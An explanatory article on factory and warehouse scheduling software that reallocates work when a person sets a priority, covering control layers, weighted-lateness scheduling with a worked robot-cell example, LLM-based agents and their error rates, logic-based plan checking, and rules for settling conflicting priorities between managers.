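# Robot production systems that reallocate work on a human priority, and who can override them

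## What are these systems, and how much do they decide for themselves today?

Many factories, warehouses and mines use software to decide which machine works on which job, which robot carries which load, and in what order. A person can sometimes change that order without redrawing the plan by setting a priority, an instruction that some job, product or customer comes before others. The software then reallocates the work, moving machines, robots, materials or time from one job to another. How well this works depends partly on mathematics and partly on authority, including whose priority counts, who may undo the result, and what the machines do when nobody can reach them.

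A customer of a plant that stamps brackets for carmakers might call to warn that its assembly line will stop by evening, and the production manager marks that customer's order urgent. The scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machine and when, gives the order a press that another job was about to use and moves the other job to the night shift. A second program, which controls the mobile robots, takes two of them off a restocking run and sends them for metal blanks. The manager only marked the order urgent, and the two programs chose the press, the robots and which job would wait.

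*Agentic AI in Manufacturing*, a marketing page from the American control equipment maker Rockwell Automation, describes a similar sequence at a car manufacturer. Several agents share the work. Agents are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, and they now often use a large language model. One validates the urgent request, another reallocates capacity, and a third confirms that components will arrive in time. Planners adjust nothing by hand. Rockwell offers this as an illustration and gives no plant name or figures, so the page is poor evidence of what runs today, though it is good evidence of what suppliers want to sell.

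### The layers of an automated site

Several layers of control separate the manager's screen from the moving press, and they work at very different speeds. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of a standard for connecting business software to plant equipment, numbers them from 0 to 4. Level 0 is the physical process, here the bending of metal. Level 1 contains the sensors and the actuators, such as motors and valves. Level 2 contains the controllers, typically industrial computers that run a fixed program repeatedly and respond in less than a second. A controller decides whether the ram comes down now, or how fast a motor turns. Machine operators and maintenance technicians command it, usually from a panel beside the machine.

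The safety layer has no number in this scheme. It consists of hardware and software, separate from the scheduler, that prevent dangerous states whatever the plan. If a hand breaks the light beam in front of the press, the ram stops, however urgent the order. The safety layer determines only whether motion may continue, and it must do so as fast as a controller would. Engineers set its limits when they commission the line. After that, people on the floor can trigger and reset it, but a planner in an office normally has no control over it.

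Sites with mobile robots also have a program called a fleet manager. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a specification from the German car industry's association, VDA, sets out what a fleet manager does at minimum. It assigns transport orders to robots, calculates routes for those that follow fixed lines, and clears deadlocks when robots block one another. It can break off a delivery to send a robot to its charger. It sends each order as a chain of points and connecting stretches, which it can extend as the robot travels. A separate channel carries "instant actions", which the robot executes at once. Decisions at this layer take seconds, and a logistics supervisor or control-room operator watches over them.

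The scheduler belongs to level 3, which covers time frames from days down to seconds. Planners and shift supervisors command it. Level 4 is business planning, which handles customer orders, purchasing and delivery dates over months, weeks and days. Sales staff and plant managers work at this level, and urgent flags often enter here too. "Real time" means different things at the two levels. At level 3, as the OPC Foundation explains, it means that information is available a few seconds after the event. At level 4 it can mean daily, or a few hours after the end of a shift. So the manager in the bracket plant may base a sensible priority on outdated stock figures from last night, while the scheduler works from press data that is seconds old.

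Where plants use agents built on language models, the agents belong in the upper layers. Zhang (2026), a mechanical engineer, explains in the essay *Agent Manufacturing* that their output varies from run to run and their response time has no firm bound, while industrial control depends on fixed cycle times. In *从“连得上”到“会思考”2026中国5G+工业互联网大会观察*, a report from a Chinese industry conference, 张 (2026) writes that Ma Pu of the automation company Kyland called the conflict between AI's uncertainty and production's need for determinism the central one in the field. Ma wants tools that can refuse a dangerous action before one fault spreads down the line. His diagnosis is hard to disagree with, though he has an interest in it because Kyland's business is the underlying technology for such tools.

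### Priorities, commands and vetoes

People on a site can intervene in ways that look alike on a screen but leave very different amounts for the software to decide. A person who sets a priority decides what comes first, and the software works out the arrangement. A direct command specifies the arrangement itself, such as having robot 12 take a pallet to press 3. An override replaces a decision the system has already made, at any layer from the plan to the motor. A planner who puts the displaced job back on its press overrides the scheduler, and a technician who drives a robot manually overrides the fleet manager. A stop is the narrowest override because it halts motion or a process without determining what happens next. Pressing the red button beside the press ends the danger but does not move the urgent order forward.

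Control also passes from people to software, and systems differ in what happens when a person doesn't respond. Some propose a plan and wait for a planner to approve it. Others act unless someone vetoes the plan in time, so no response counts as consent. A third kind acts without asking, within limits that a person set beforehand, and the planner may learn of the change only from the new schedule. All of these are forms of delegated control, and one site can use several at once. Even in a plant where a planner approves every schedule change, for example, nobody approves each robot's route.

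The industrial software company HighByte sells an agent with a setting of this kind. *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an IIoT World article sponsored by HighByte, describes three modes: fully manual, AI-assisted and fully autonomous. Customers in production use the AI-assisted mode, in which the agent proposes changes that cover roughly 80 percent of the configuration work and an operator accepts or rejects each one. HighByte's technology chief, Aron Semle, said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." A vendor has little reason to undersell its own feature, although HighByte also earns money from tools that restrict what agents can access. The agent configures data connections and does not move robots, but the case for human review is hardly weaker when the result is physical.

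Zhang proposes that people set the goals, approve any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, and audit the rest afterwards. This depends heavily on whoever estimates the risk. If an agent rates its own reallocation as routine, it skips the approval step.

Zhang also distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that are often confused. Industrial agents have existed for decades. In the classic design, the machines' agents bid for each job, using messages, rules and an objective that designers fixed in advance. Zhang calls this thin autonomy, because an agent chooses only its bid. An agent with thick autonomy can partly rewrite the procedure as it runs, for example by suggesting a workaround for a tool that has failed in a new way or by dropping a sub-goal that no longer makes sense. Engineers made the older systems safe largely by limiting what agents could express, and Zhang argues that this solution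 does not carry over to thick autonomy. A planner who delegates to a thick system does not have a list of everything it might do, as they would with a thin one.

### What runs today

The most systematic evidence on the newer agents comes from *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, May 2026), a review of publications on industrial agents that use foundation models, the broad class of pretrained models that includes large language models. The reviewers searched four databases on 8 September 2025 and found 2,341 separate records. A language model scored the titles and abstracts for relevance, and the reviewers assessed the full texts of those that met a cut-off they had calibrated on hand-labelled samples. They included the 88 publications that described a concrete industrial application in which a foundation model took part in control or decisions.

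The reviewers rated each of the 88 systems on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Sixty-six (75.0%) were at levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration, and 14 were lower. Only eight (9.1%) offered evidence at levels 7 to 9. Level 7 includes system prototypes, so even fewer may have been in daily use.

Seventy-one of the 88 systems assisted users in some way. Fifteen did planning, 11 scheduling and 10 dispatching, the three jobs that the bracket plant needs. Henkel and colleagues compared the systems with an earlier review of 145 publications on conventional industrial agents and digital twins (software replicas of equipment). Planning made up 35.6% of the purposes recorded in that review and 6.5% in the new set. Negotiation, which agents use to settle rival claims on the same machine, appeared in three of the 88 systems, 39 percentage points below the older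 figure. The reviewers suspect that invented facts and unstable output have kept engineers from trusting these models with plans. They add that most of the systems contain few agents, which leaves little to negotiate. They also think conventional algorithms are still better at scheduling.

In the opening case, moving an urgent order up the queue does not require a language model. Where plants do this automatically, ordinary optimisation software can do the arithmetic. The layer above, which would interpret what the manager wants and decide which other work may be delayed, is immature.

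The reviewers acknowledge the review's main limitations. Companies often keep working systems confidential, so a survey of publications undercounts them. The reviewers also coded only what each text reported, and a system may do more than its paper mentions. Another limitation is the search date, which excludes everything published in the following year. Models have improved in that time. At the drug company Bayer, an agent that retrieves production data gave better answers as its underlying models improved, according to IIoT World. The 9.1% is therefore a weak estimate of how many factories use such agents. Zhang quotes the same percentages and provides no second measurement. Zhang also concedes that the essay's own example of agents negotiating over a busy press is a composite that no deployed system fully matches.

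Newer reports from China do describe agents that allocate real work. At the telecommunications company ZTE's base in Nanjing, more than 80 agents decide which box goes to which point on the production line and when, according to a company vice president in Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). At night, one agent reads the next day's orders and has the most needed materials moved closer to the lines. By ZTE's own figures, the monthly distance travelled to collect materials has fallen from more than 400,000 metres to about 160,000. ZTE has delegated these decisions to the agents, but a mistake does little harm, since a box in the wrong aisle causes a delay of only a few minutes. The article does not identify who can reverse an agent's choice. In the same article, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, warns that agents are still not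 reliable enough for long tasks, which limits their use in core operations.

Midea's washing-machine plant in Jingzhou reportedly goes further. Yicai's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification* describes a "factory brain" that schedules tasks for 14 agents across 38 kinds of work, and KrASIA reports a 90% improvement in scheduling response. The plant's certification as the first AI agent factory came from a body that certifies world records. Caixin's *Midea Unveils Groundbreaking AI Factory* (2025) reports that people are "no longer the primary operators" but that quality inspectors still work there, guided by AI glasses.

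Other suppliers make more general claims. Xiao Zhe, co-founder of the software company Black Lake Technologies, says in ChinaTechNews' *China Now Has 1,260 5G Factories and AI Agents Running Assembly Lines* (2026) that agents now manage production schedules dynamically. The head of Bosch Connected Industry, writing in Fortune (2025), argues that agents need a problem to solve but don't need a user to click a button. Neither names a plant where a person has stopped approving the schedule.

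"Dark factories" can run with the lights off because the floor needs no workers. That does not show how much a plant decides for itself, since an operator may still decide every change of plan. At one dark factory, the appliance maker TCL's site in Guangzhou, an air conditioner leaves an unmanned line every seven seconds. Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026) reports that the site has more than 2,000 agents, which help most with product inspection. At TCL's rival Gree, a line that once needed over 70 people still has 20 at 80% automation. In the dark plant of a mining subsidiary of the steelmaker Ansteel, staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away (武 and 洪, 2026, *探访“黑灯工厂”*).

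Testing has not caught up with these systems. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that an industry conference in Beijing in December 2026 held a forum on the reliability testing of industrial agents and on whether agents from different makers can work together.

Three problems arise when a person's priorities can change how a plant allocates its work. First, priorities can conflict. Two managers with different customers can each mark an order urgent, and the software needs a rule for ranking them. Tao Yaming, a product manager at China Unicom, told 张 that management is the hard part of making agents cooperate, because somebody has to know what result they want. Second, planners, supervisors, customers and sometimes governments can dispute who has authority, and VDA's specification expressly excludes both prioritisation and operational responsibilities.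 Third, operators can lose contact with the machines, leaving them unable to see them, command them, or both. Under VDA's rules, a robot that drops off the network keeps its order and continues to the last point released to it, even if the manager has since decided that something else comes first.

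## How does a priority become a new production plan?

When the manager in the bracket plant marks an order urgent, the software first converts that flag into a number or a class it can calculate with. Two priorities can conflict only after this conversion. The scheduler then recomputes the plan, and a person or a program checks it. Finally, the control software dispatches the work, which means sending each job to its machine or robot. A mistake at any step can leave the plant with an orderly plan that does not do what the manager wanted.

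### From an urgent flag to a number

The manager may set a priority by ticking a box in the order system, bringing a due date forward or typing a sentence to an agent. A scheduler can't calculate with the word "urgent", so somebody has to decide beforehand how it should treat an urgent job. The priority may put the job in a rush class, and every job in that class then goes ahead of every standard job, however long the standard jobs are delayed. Alternatively, it may give the job a weight, a number for how much an hour's delay to this job matters compared with an hour's delay to another. If a rush job has a weight of 2, the scheduler will delay an ordinary job of weight 1 by up to two hours to save one hour on the rush job.

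With weights in place, the scheduler can search for the plan with the least weighted lateness:

$$L = \sum_j w_j \max(0,\; C_j - d_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of job $j$, $C_j$ is the hour it finishes, and $d_j$ is the hour it is due. The "max" sets the lateness of an early job to zero, so finishing one job two hours early doesn't offset finishing another two hours late. Researchers usually call this sum total weighted tardiness.

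A priority class works like a weight so large that no delay to standard jobs can outweigh a minute's delay to a rush job. This is easy to explain on the shop floor, but it removes the formula's trade-off between rush and standard jobs. An ordinary weight keeps the trade-off, but somebody must choose the number, and that person may not be the manager who marks a job as urgent. An engineer who set "urgent" to 5 when the plant installed the software has already decided how many hours of delay to other customers' jobs count as much as one hour of delay to an urgent job.

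### One robot cell and one rush job

Suppose a robot cell has three jobs waiting. Job A takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4, B takes 3 hours and is due at hour 7, and C takes 5 hours and is due at hour 12. Each has a weight of 1. In that order, they all finish exactly on time. Just before A starts, a rush job arrives that takes 3 hours and is due at hour 3. The cell cannot interrupt a job once it has begun, so the scheduler can put the rush job in any of four places in the queue. In the table, $w$ is the weight of the rush job.

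| Place of the rush job | Rush job late by | A, B and C late by, in total | Weighted lateness | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.8 | At w = 1 | At w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 h | 9 h | 9 | 9 | 9 | **9** | **9** |
| Second, after A | 4 h | 6 h | 6 + 4w | 8 | 9.2 | 10 | 46 |
| Third, after B | 7 h | 3 h | 3 + 7w | 6.5 | **8.6** | 10 | 73 |
| Last | 12 h | 0 h | 12w | **6** | 9.6 | 12 | 120 |

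The scheduler could also reorder A, B and C, but that would never improve on the best entry in the table. Putting the rush job last gives the lowest value when 12w is less than 3 + 7w, which holds for weights below 0.6. Third place is best for weights between 0.6 and 6/7, or about 0.86. Above that, 3 + 7w exceeds 9, so first place is best. Second place is never best, because third place has a lower value at every weight where second place beats first.

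At a weight of 1, the rush job has no special priority but still goes first because it is due early. If a manager raises the weight to 10, or to 1,000, the plan stays the same, with A, B and C 9 hours late in total. The extra weight would matter only if something else changed, such as a second rush job competing for the same hours.

The 9 hours of delay can also be divided differently among customers. If the cell runs the rush job, then A, B and C, each of the three ordinary jobs is 3 hours late. If it runs B before A, then B is on time, C is 3 hours late and A is 6 hours late. The total is still 9, so the formula rates the two plans equal. But the second plan is worse for the customer waiting for A, and if that customer's own line stops after four hours without parts, somebody has to put that into the formula or choose between the plans by hand.

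### Recomputing the schedule

The scheduler can try all 24 sequences of four jobs, but 20 jobs have more than two billion billion possible sequences. Most real jobs also pass through several machines. Plants therefore need methods that are quicker than trying every sequence.

A dispatching rule is the simplest method. Whenever a machine becomes free, it takes the waiting job that ranks highest on some fixed measure, such as order of arrival or earliest due date. Neither of those two rules uses the weight, so in the robot cell order of arrival always puts the rush job last and earliest due date always puts it first. Another rule ranks jobs by weight divided by hours of work, which gives the best sequence when every job will be late anyway. Here some jobs can still be on time. At a weight of 0.8, the rule runs B first, then the rush job, then A, then C, for a weighted lateness of 11.4, compared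 with 8.6 for the best plan. It puts B first because B is short, although B could have waited four hours and A could not wait at all.

Rules like these take almost no computing time, and a supervisor can predict what they will do. *DScheLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research in which software learns to switch among the rules as conditions on the floor change.

Full re-optimisation discards the old sequence and solves the whole problem again. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard version, called the job shop. Each job is a series of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. An operation cannot start until the previous operation in the same job has finished. A machine can do only one operation at a time, so the solver must order every pair of operations that share a machine. The possible combinations of these choices multiply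 so fast that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Good solvers rule out whole groups of sequences without trying them, and on a large problem a planner can set a time limit and use the best plan found by then.

The choice of objective matters as much as how well the solver minimises it. Zhang and colleagues minimise the makespan, the hour at which the last job finishes. In the robot cell, all 24 sequences finish at hour 15, so a scheduler that minimised only makespan would rate them equally, and the manager's urgent flag would have no effect.

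Solving the whole schedule again can also move jobs that the rush order doesn't affect, and each move means that someone has to fetch different materials or change a tool. Local repair changes only the jobs that have to change. *MAFIG* (Zhao, Si and colleagues, 2026) contrasts both kinds of repair with robust scheduling, in which planners build spare time and capacity into the plan in advance. Critics find robust scheduling too conservative, since the plant gives up output every day to guard against events that may not come. Repairing the plan after a disruption avoids that daily loss, but a slow repair lets the delay spread from job to job, and frequent rescheduling adds a heavy computing load.

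Plants can limit either method with a frozen window, a period starting now in which the scheduler may not change anything. It protects work about to start, for which people have already fitted tools and fetched materials. A four-hour window in the robot cell would protect job A. The rush job could then start at hour 4 at the earliest, so it would finish at least four hours late whatever its weight. Last place would still be best for the rush job at weights below 0.6, but third place would now be best from 0.6 to 1, and second place above 1. The urgent flag, which changed nothing before, would therefore move the rush job ahead of B. It could not move the rush job ahead of A unless somebody with the authority to break the window did so.

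### Letting the machines bid

The methods described so far assume one scheduler with complete information. Machine agents can instead allocate work among themselves, and the classic method is the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid G. Smith published in 1980. An agent with work to place announces it, and agents that could do the work reply with bids. The announcing agent awards the job to the best bidder, which then commits to doing it.

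In the example, an agent for the rush job would announce 3 hours of work due at hour 3. Each cell's agent would calculate how much the cell's weighted lateness would rise if it delivered the rush job on time, and bid that number. The cell with A, B and C would bid 9. A neighbouring cell with only one job, which takes 6 hours and is due at hour 12, would bid 0 because that job would still finish at hour 9. The neighbour would win the rush job without any agent needing information about the whole plant.

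However, bidding for one job at a time can miss the best plan. Suppose the neighbouring cell lacks the tool for the rush job but could do job C. The best plan then sends C next door, where both jobs still finish on time, and leaves A and B 3 hours late each, for a total of 6 hours. A round of bids for the rush job alone would never find this plan because C is not up for bidding, so the total delay would be 9 hours.

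Henkel and colleagues found that few of the newer agents negotiate. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) cites one physical shop floor where machine agents negotiate in ordinary language over which machine takes a job. The paper's own experiment, by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, is closer to a test of how much each agent needs to see. They simulated a small factory with six stations around a conveyor and ran nine production challenges ten times each. A single agent in charge of everything solved 93% on average, and so did a group of agents that passed work and messages to their neighbours. A central coordinator with a helper at each station scored lower overall. But when one stretch of the conveyor failed without reporting a fault, only the coordinator found a way round it in all ten runs,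 which the researchers attributed to its view of the whole factory.

### What language models add

Before scheduling begins, a language model can translate a manager's instruction into terms the scheduler can use. For example, "Get the bracket order out tonight, but leave the medical parts alone" becomes a due date, a weight and a constraint that the medical jobs keep their slots. In a conventional plant, a planner does this by hand.

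*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a system that turns a priority into a new production plan automatically, tested on four simulated lines where robot arms sort surgical instruments. A language model converts the operator's sentence into a structured request that specifies the lines, the instruments and the limits to respect. The software then generates three candidate plans, which vary only what the operator left open, and runs each in a digital twin of the lines. It discards any plan that breaks a fixed constraint, ranks the rest and presents the best one with its evidence. The operator can accept the plan, revise it or cancel.

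When this works, it is useful even if the system can't meet the request. A request for at least 90 instruments an hour on line 1 produced a plan that reached 91.6 in simulation. When the request was for 120 an hour on every line, the system produced three candidate plans, rejected them because they all fell short, and asked for a different target.

Another request was to put instruments other than scissors first. The language model turned this into a first-come, first-served rule. The simulation then ran the wrong rule and correctly reported no deviation from it. The plan failed only because its throughput was too low. If throughput had been slightly higher, the operator would probably have received a well-documented recommendation for a plan that did not follow the requested priority.

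All 12 structured outputs that Ko and Lin checked for format were valid, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed. Three of ten requests for a new plan went through without manual correction. The system behaved as expected in 18 of 28 test cases, counting correct refusals. It caught seven of eight deliberately invalid inputs, missing a throughput target for "line -2". In a separate trial, three models each handled the same request three times. The request set a target for line 1 within a simulation of all four lines. All nine answers had the right format, but only two kept the meaning. One model applied the target to all four lines every time.

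The models were small enough to run on a local server, and the researchers played the operators themselves, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would misread a real planner's request. The kind of error is more worrying than the rate, because neither a format check nor a simulation can detect it when both start from the mistranslated request. Ko and Lin want to directly compare the original sentence, the structured request and the scenario that the simulator runs. A plant could start more simply, by showing the manager the priority rule in plain words before the system computes anything.

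Their system took about ten minutes to complete the whole process. The first useful reply came after 13 seconds on average, and simulation took almost three minutes. That is fast enough for an order due this evening but far too slow to redirect a robot already on its way.

A language model can also try to write the schedule itself. Zhang and colleagues, at Beihang University in Beijing, trained a 7-billion-parameter Huawei model on 20,000 examples whose answers came from a conventional solver. The examples covered new and cancelled jobs, changed processing times, changed machines and maintenance. After one small disturbance, the model writes the new schedule directly. If several disturbances happen at once, it restates the problem in a standard form and passes it to the solver.

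The researchers tested each mode on 30 disturbances to a classic benchmark with six jobs and six machines. When the model wrote the schedules directly, 22 of the 30 (73.33%) were feasible and 14 (46.67%) were optimal. The other eight broke at least one constraint, so the plant could not have run them as written. When the model restated the problem for the solver, the solver could read every output. When allowed to choose between the modes, the model chose correctly for every simple case but only a third of the complex ones. In the remaining complex cases, it tried to write a schedule directly, even though it was least likely to succeed that way in such cases.

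A solver can easily schedule job shops of this size, and it supplied the answers the language model was trained on, so even a flawless model could only match it here. The results therefore favour using the model to translate the priority into a formal scheduling problem and the solver to produce the schedule. The scissors problem would remain, because a solver will optimise the wrong problem if that problem is well formed.

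Zhao and colleagues give language models a larger role and let them change the scheduler's own code. In their system, one agent reads a description of an emergency and finds the scheduler functions it affects. Another rewrites those functions or adds new ones. Because the agents work on a few functions at a time, small local models can do the job quickly. In simulations, the system succeeded in 98.49% of port emergencies, 94.97% of warehouse emergencies and 97.50% of deck-scheduling emergencies, with average processing times between 0.19 and 0.33 seconds. These rates are high for a prototype, but the system still failed in about one warehouse emergency in twenty. It also stores successful changes in a library for later use, so a rule that an agent wrote during an emergency could still apply to ordinary orders the following week.

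### Simulated plans and human decisions at Erlangen

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that industrial agents often still follow predefined workflows. One of the more concrete accounts of agents planning rush orders in a working factory comes from a Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, which makes drives and frequency converters and employs about 1,000 people. In October 2026, Siemens announced that an AI agent now supports the plant's planners, who previously weighed capacity, materials, delivery dates and production lines against each other from experience. When new orders arrive, the agent generates several production scenarios and shows the planners how each would affect a defined set of performance measures. A digital twin of the entire plant validates the proposals before anyone puts them into effect.

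The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), which developed the system with Siemens, describes in a little more detail how it handles rush orders. Its agents run simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supply levels and each line's setup, and the planner no longer has to query each system by hand. The existing orders correspond to A, B and C in the robot cell, and a planner who sees how late each would be can make the choice that the formula leaves open.

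In production planning, a human ultimately decides in dialogue with the agents, according to *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*, a story from the German news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. NVIDIA's design lets developers define which decisions require an operator's review, so another plant could require review for different decisions. Siemens plans full autonomy at Erlangen but has not yet achieved it. Its page about the partnership with NVIDIA, *Bringing AI to the physical world*, lists among its aims digital twins that optimise "without human intervention".

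Both companies say the system can enable cost savings of "up to 20 percent". That figure is a maximum, Siemens' announcement gives no baseline for it, and both companies have products to sell. They have been testing in live production, which is better evidence than any simulation study that the workflow fits a real plant, but it is harder to tell how much better the resulting plans are.

The planner's final say also has limits. A planner who chooses among three scenarios can only pick the best of those, and the agent may not have generated a better one. The scenarios also share one digital twin, so if it underestimates the time for a changeover, the error affects every plan that needs one and carries into later checks that use the twin's figures. Ko and Lin raise this problem about their own system and call for measurements from physical equipment, independent of the simulator.

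### Checking a plan against rules

Each run of a simulation follows one sequence of events. When several robots work in parallel, small differences in timing can change the order in which they finish, and a dangerous order may not come up in any run. A logical check can cover every order the plan allows.

*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to plans written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the paper's simplest scenario, two robot arms carry parts, including a small gear and a pin, to a shared assembly board. One rule requires the pin to move before the gear.

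1. A person who knows the site writes the rules in ordinary language. The language model sorts each rule into fields, such as the type of rule, the product, the machine and the event. Each event becomes a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, for example that arm 1 has picked up part A at a certain printer.

2. The software builds each rule into a formula in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. An ordering rule has the form $\neg B \; U \; A$, which means that B does not happen until A has happened. An exclusion rule has the form $G\,\neg(C \wedge D)$, which means that at no moment do C and D happen together.

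3. The software converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. The automaton for the ordering rule starts in a waiting state. If A comes first, it moves to a state where the rule is satisfied. If B comes first, it moves to a violation state.

4. The language model writes the plan as a set of tasks, each with a list of the tasks that must finish before it can start. The software expands this into a second automaton, which contains every combined state that the robots can reach as tasks start and finish.

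5. The checker explores the two automata together. From the starting pair of states it follows each event that could come next, updates both, and continues until it has visited every pair it can reach. If any path leads to a violation state, the plan fails. If none does, the plan obeys that rule, and the checker moves on to the next one.

A failed plan goes back to the language model with the broken rule and the path that led to the violation. In the example, the path shows the gear starting to move before the pin. The natural fix is to add the pin's move to the tasks that must finish before the gear's move. The model has at most five attempts.

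Lim and colleagues ran each of three scenarios twenty times. For comparison, they also had the model plan with the same rules in its instructions but without the checker.

| Robots, parts and rules | Rules satisfied, model alone | Rules satisfied, with checker | Average repair attempts | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.10 s |
| 3, 4 and 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1.53 s |
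| 4, 6 and 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 25.46 s |

Telling the language model the rules was not enough, since it still broke half of them in two of the three scenarios. The checker helped a great deal, but the figures stay below 100% because it only finds violations, and the model still has to repair them. The remaining failures are less serious than they look because the checker has already found the violations, so a site can refuse to dispatch those plans and call a planner.

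The growth in the number of states is a bigger obstacle. The largest scenario had only twice as many robots as the smallest, but the number of combined states the checker explored rose from 170 to 14,618. The method as it stands cannot handle a hall with fifty robots. Lim and colleagues propose splitting the check among subsystems.

The guarantee also assumes, as Lim and colleagues state, that a domain expert has confirmed that the formulas capture what the rules mean. The language model helps translate the rules as well as write the plan. If it mistranslates a rule, the checker will prove that the plan obeys the wrong rule, just as Ko and Lin's simulator found no deviation from first come, first served. An expert's time is probably better spent checking rules than checking plans, because a site has far fewer rules and they last longer. Where new products bring new rules every week, the expert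 becomes the bottleneck, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. No proof can cover a hazard that nobody wrote a rule for, so the safety layer underneath has to stay.

A site could also write the manager's priority as one of these rules, such as that no other job may start on the cell until the rush job has finished. The checker could then confirm that a plan complies. But this turns the priority into a class. The checker tests only whether the plan follows the rule, regardless of the 9 hours of delay to A, B and C. The scheduler or the planner must still weigh that delay.

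### Sending the work out

After the checks, the scheduler releases the new plan. The cell receives the program for the rush job, the fleet manager receives transport orders for that job's materials, and the displaced jobs get new start times. Jobs further down the queue can stay provisional so they can be moved if the plan changes again.

An agent that dispatches work can still choose a command that makes no sense at that moment. To avoid this, Köhle and colleagues use software that works out which commands are physically possible before each decision and removes the others from the agent's list. For instance, the agent cannot order an inspection until the part is inside the inspection station.

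Some commands fail even though the equipment reports success. Köhle and colleagues simulated a conveyor fault in which the belt accepted a command but nothing moved. The coordinating agent compared the part's expected position with its actual one and routed later parts around the blocked section. A scheduler that relied on the equipment's report would keep the rush job marked as under way while its parts sat on the belt.

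## What happens when two people give conflicting priorities?

A single rush job made the ordinary jobs in the robot cell 9 hours late in total. Now suppose two managers each enter a rush job just before job A starts. Each rush job takes 3 hours and is due at hour 3, and each manager gives theirs a weight of 10. The cell has 6 hours of work due in 3 hours, so one of the rush jobs must be 3 hours late. The weighted lateness is 47 whichever rush job goes first, so the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

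The ordinary jobs cannot start until hour 6. The best order for them is now B, A, C, which makes B 2 hours late, A 9 and C 6, for a total of 17 hours. The managers may argue about 3 hours, but the longest delay falls on job A, which neither of them mentioned and whose customer doesn't know about the argument.

The scheduler still has to produce one plan, so it uses a tie-break rule to choose which job goes first. The rule may favour the lower order number, the earlier entry or whichever job the solver reads first. Even if nobody chose that rule deliberately, it determines whose customer waits, and the finished schedule doesn't show that there was a tie.

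### Rules for choosing between two managers

The simplest rule is to follow the latest command. This works when one person is correcting an earlier mistake, but when two people disagree, it gives each a reason to enter the same job again, and the cell's plan changes each time.

A plant can settle conflicts by rank, so that the plant manager's priority beats the shift supervisor's. This is quick, and everyone knows who answers for the result. But rank doesn't reflect how much a customer will lose, so a plant manager's passing preference can displace a supervisor's emergency. Rank also can't settle a conflict between two managers at the same level. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, warn that encoding seniority alone can reinforce imbalances of power. They would base authority on an explicit policy on matters such as ownership and delegation, and let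 users contest the outcome. In a plant, that could mean the maintenance lead decides when a robot goes for repair, even if someone more senior wants to use it.

Strict priority classes rank kinds of work instead of people. They make sense when one kind of work should almost always come before another, such as a safety repair before any order. They rule out trade-offs between classes, so they fail when the right choice depends on the amounts involved. The two rush jobs would also be in the same class, so they would still be tied.

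Weights allow such trade-offs, but a small difference in weight can decide which job goes first. If one manager enters 11 instead of 10, that manager's job goes first and gains three hours, though probably neither manager could explain why 11 was right. A sum of weighted hours also ignores how the delay is spread across jobs. If the formula squared each job's hours late, long delays would count disproportionately, and the ordinary jobs would run in the order A, B, C, each 6 hours late. Their total would rise from 17 hours to 18, but no job would be 9 hours late.

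Internal prices charge managers for the delay they cause. Suppose the plan already includes one rush job, and the ordinary jobs are 9 hours late. A second manager who accepts second place adds 8 hours to that delay, at a price of 8 points. Taking first place would also delay the other rush job by 3 hours, at 10 points an hour, raising the price to 38 points. A manager who would lose less than 30 points by waiting three hours should therefore take second place, and nobody has to judge whose case is more convincing.

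Pricing has some theoretical support. *The Impact of Revenue-Maximizing Priority Pricing on Customer Delay Costs* models a single supplier whose customers lose different amounts by waiting. When each customer minimises only their own costs, the price that earns the supplier the most also minimises the expected cost of delay across all customers. The result fails when customers coordinate their priority orders, which managers in one building can easily do. Budgets are also a problem because points have to be scarce to mean anything, and a department with plenty left at the end of the year can outbid one with a greater need.

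The last option is to refer the conflict to a named person, who can ask about things no formula includes, such as whether one customer has enough parts to last until hour 5 or would accept half a batch now. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses agents that serve several parties, describes whose interests come first as a governance choice, not a purely technical one. It lists systems that escalate such conflicts for resolution as one research direction.

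Referring a conflict to a person is slow, however, and that person may be asleep. If the cell stood idle for one hour awaiting a decision, the weighted lateness would rise from 47 to 70. The scheduler therefore needs a deadline for the answer and a default if none comes. A reasonable arrangement would keep strict classes for safety and use weights for ordinary trade-offs. It would refer only ties between managers of equal authority and plans that delay an uninvolved job by more than a set number of hours.

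### Priority inflation

Weights work only if people report them honestly, and people have good reason to inflate them. Suppose the manager responsible for job A sees that it will be 9 hours late and marks it urgent too, with a weight of 10. The table shows how late each job is in the best plan as other managers do the same.

| Jobs with a weight of 10 | Second rush job | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
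| Both rush jobs | 3 h | 9 h | 2 h | 6 h |
| Both rush jobs and A | 3 h | 6 h | 6 h | 6 h |
| Both rush jobs, A and B | 3 h | 9 h | 2 h | 6 h |
| All five jobs | 3 h | 9 h | 2 h | 6 h |

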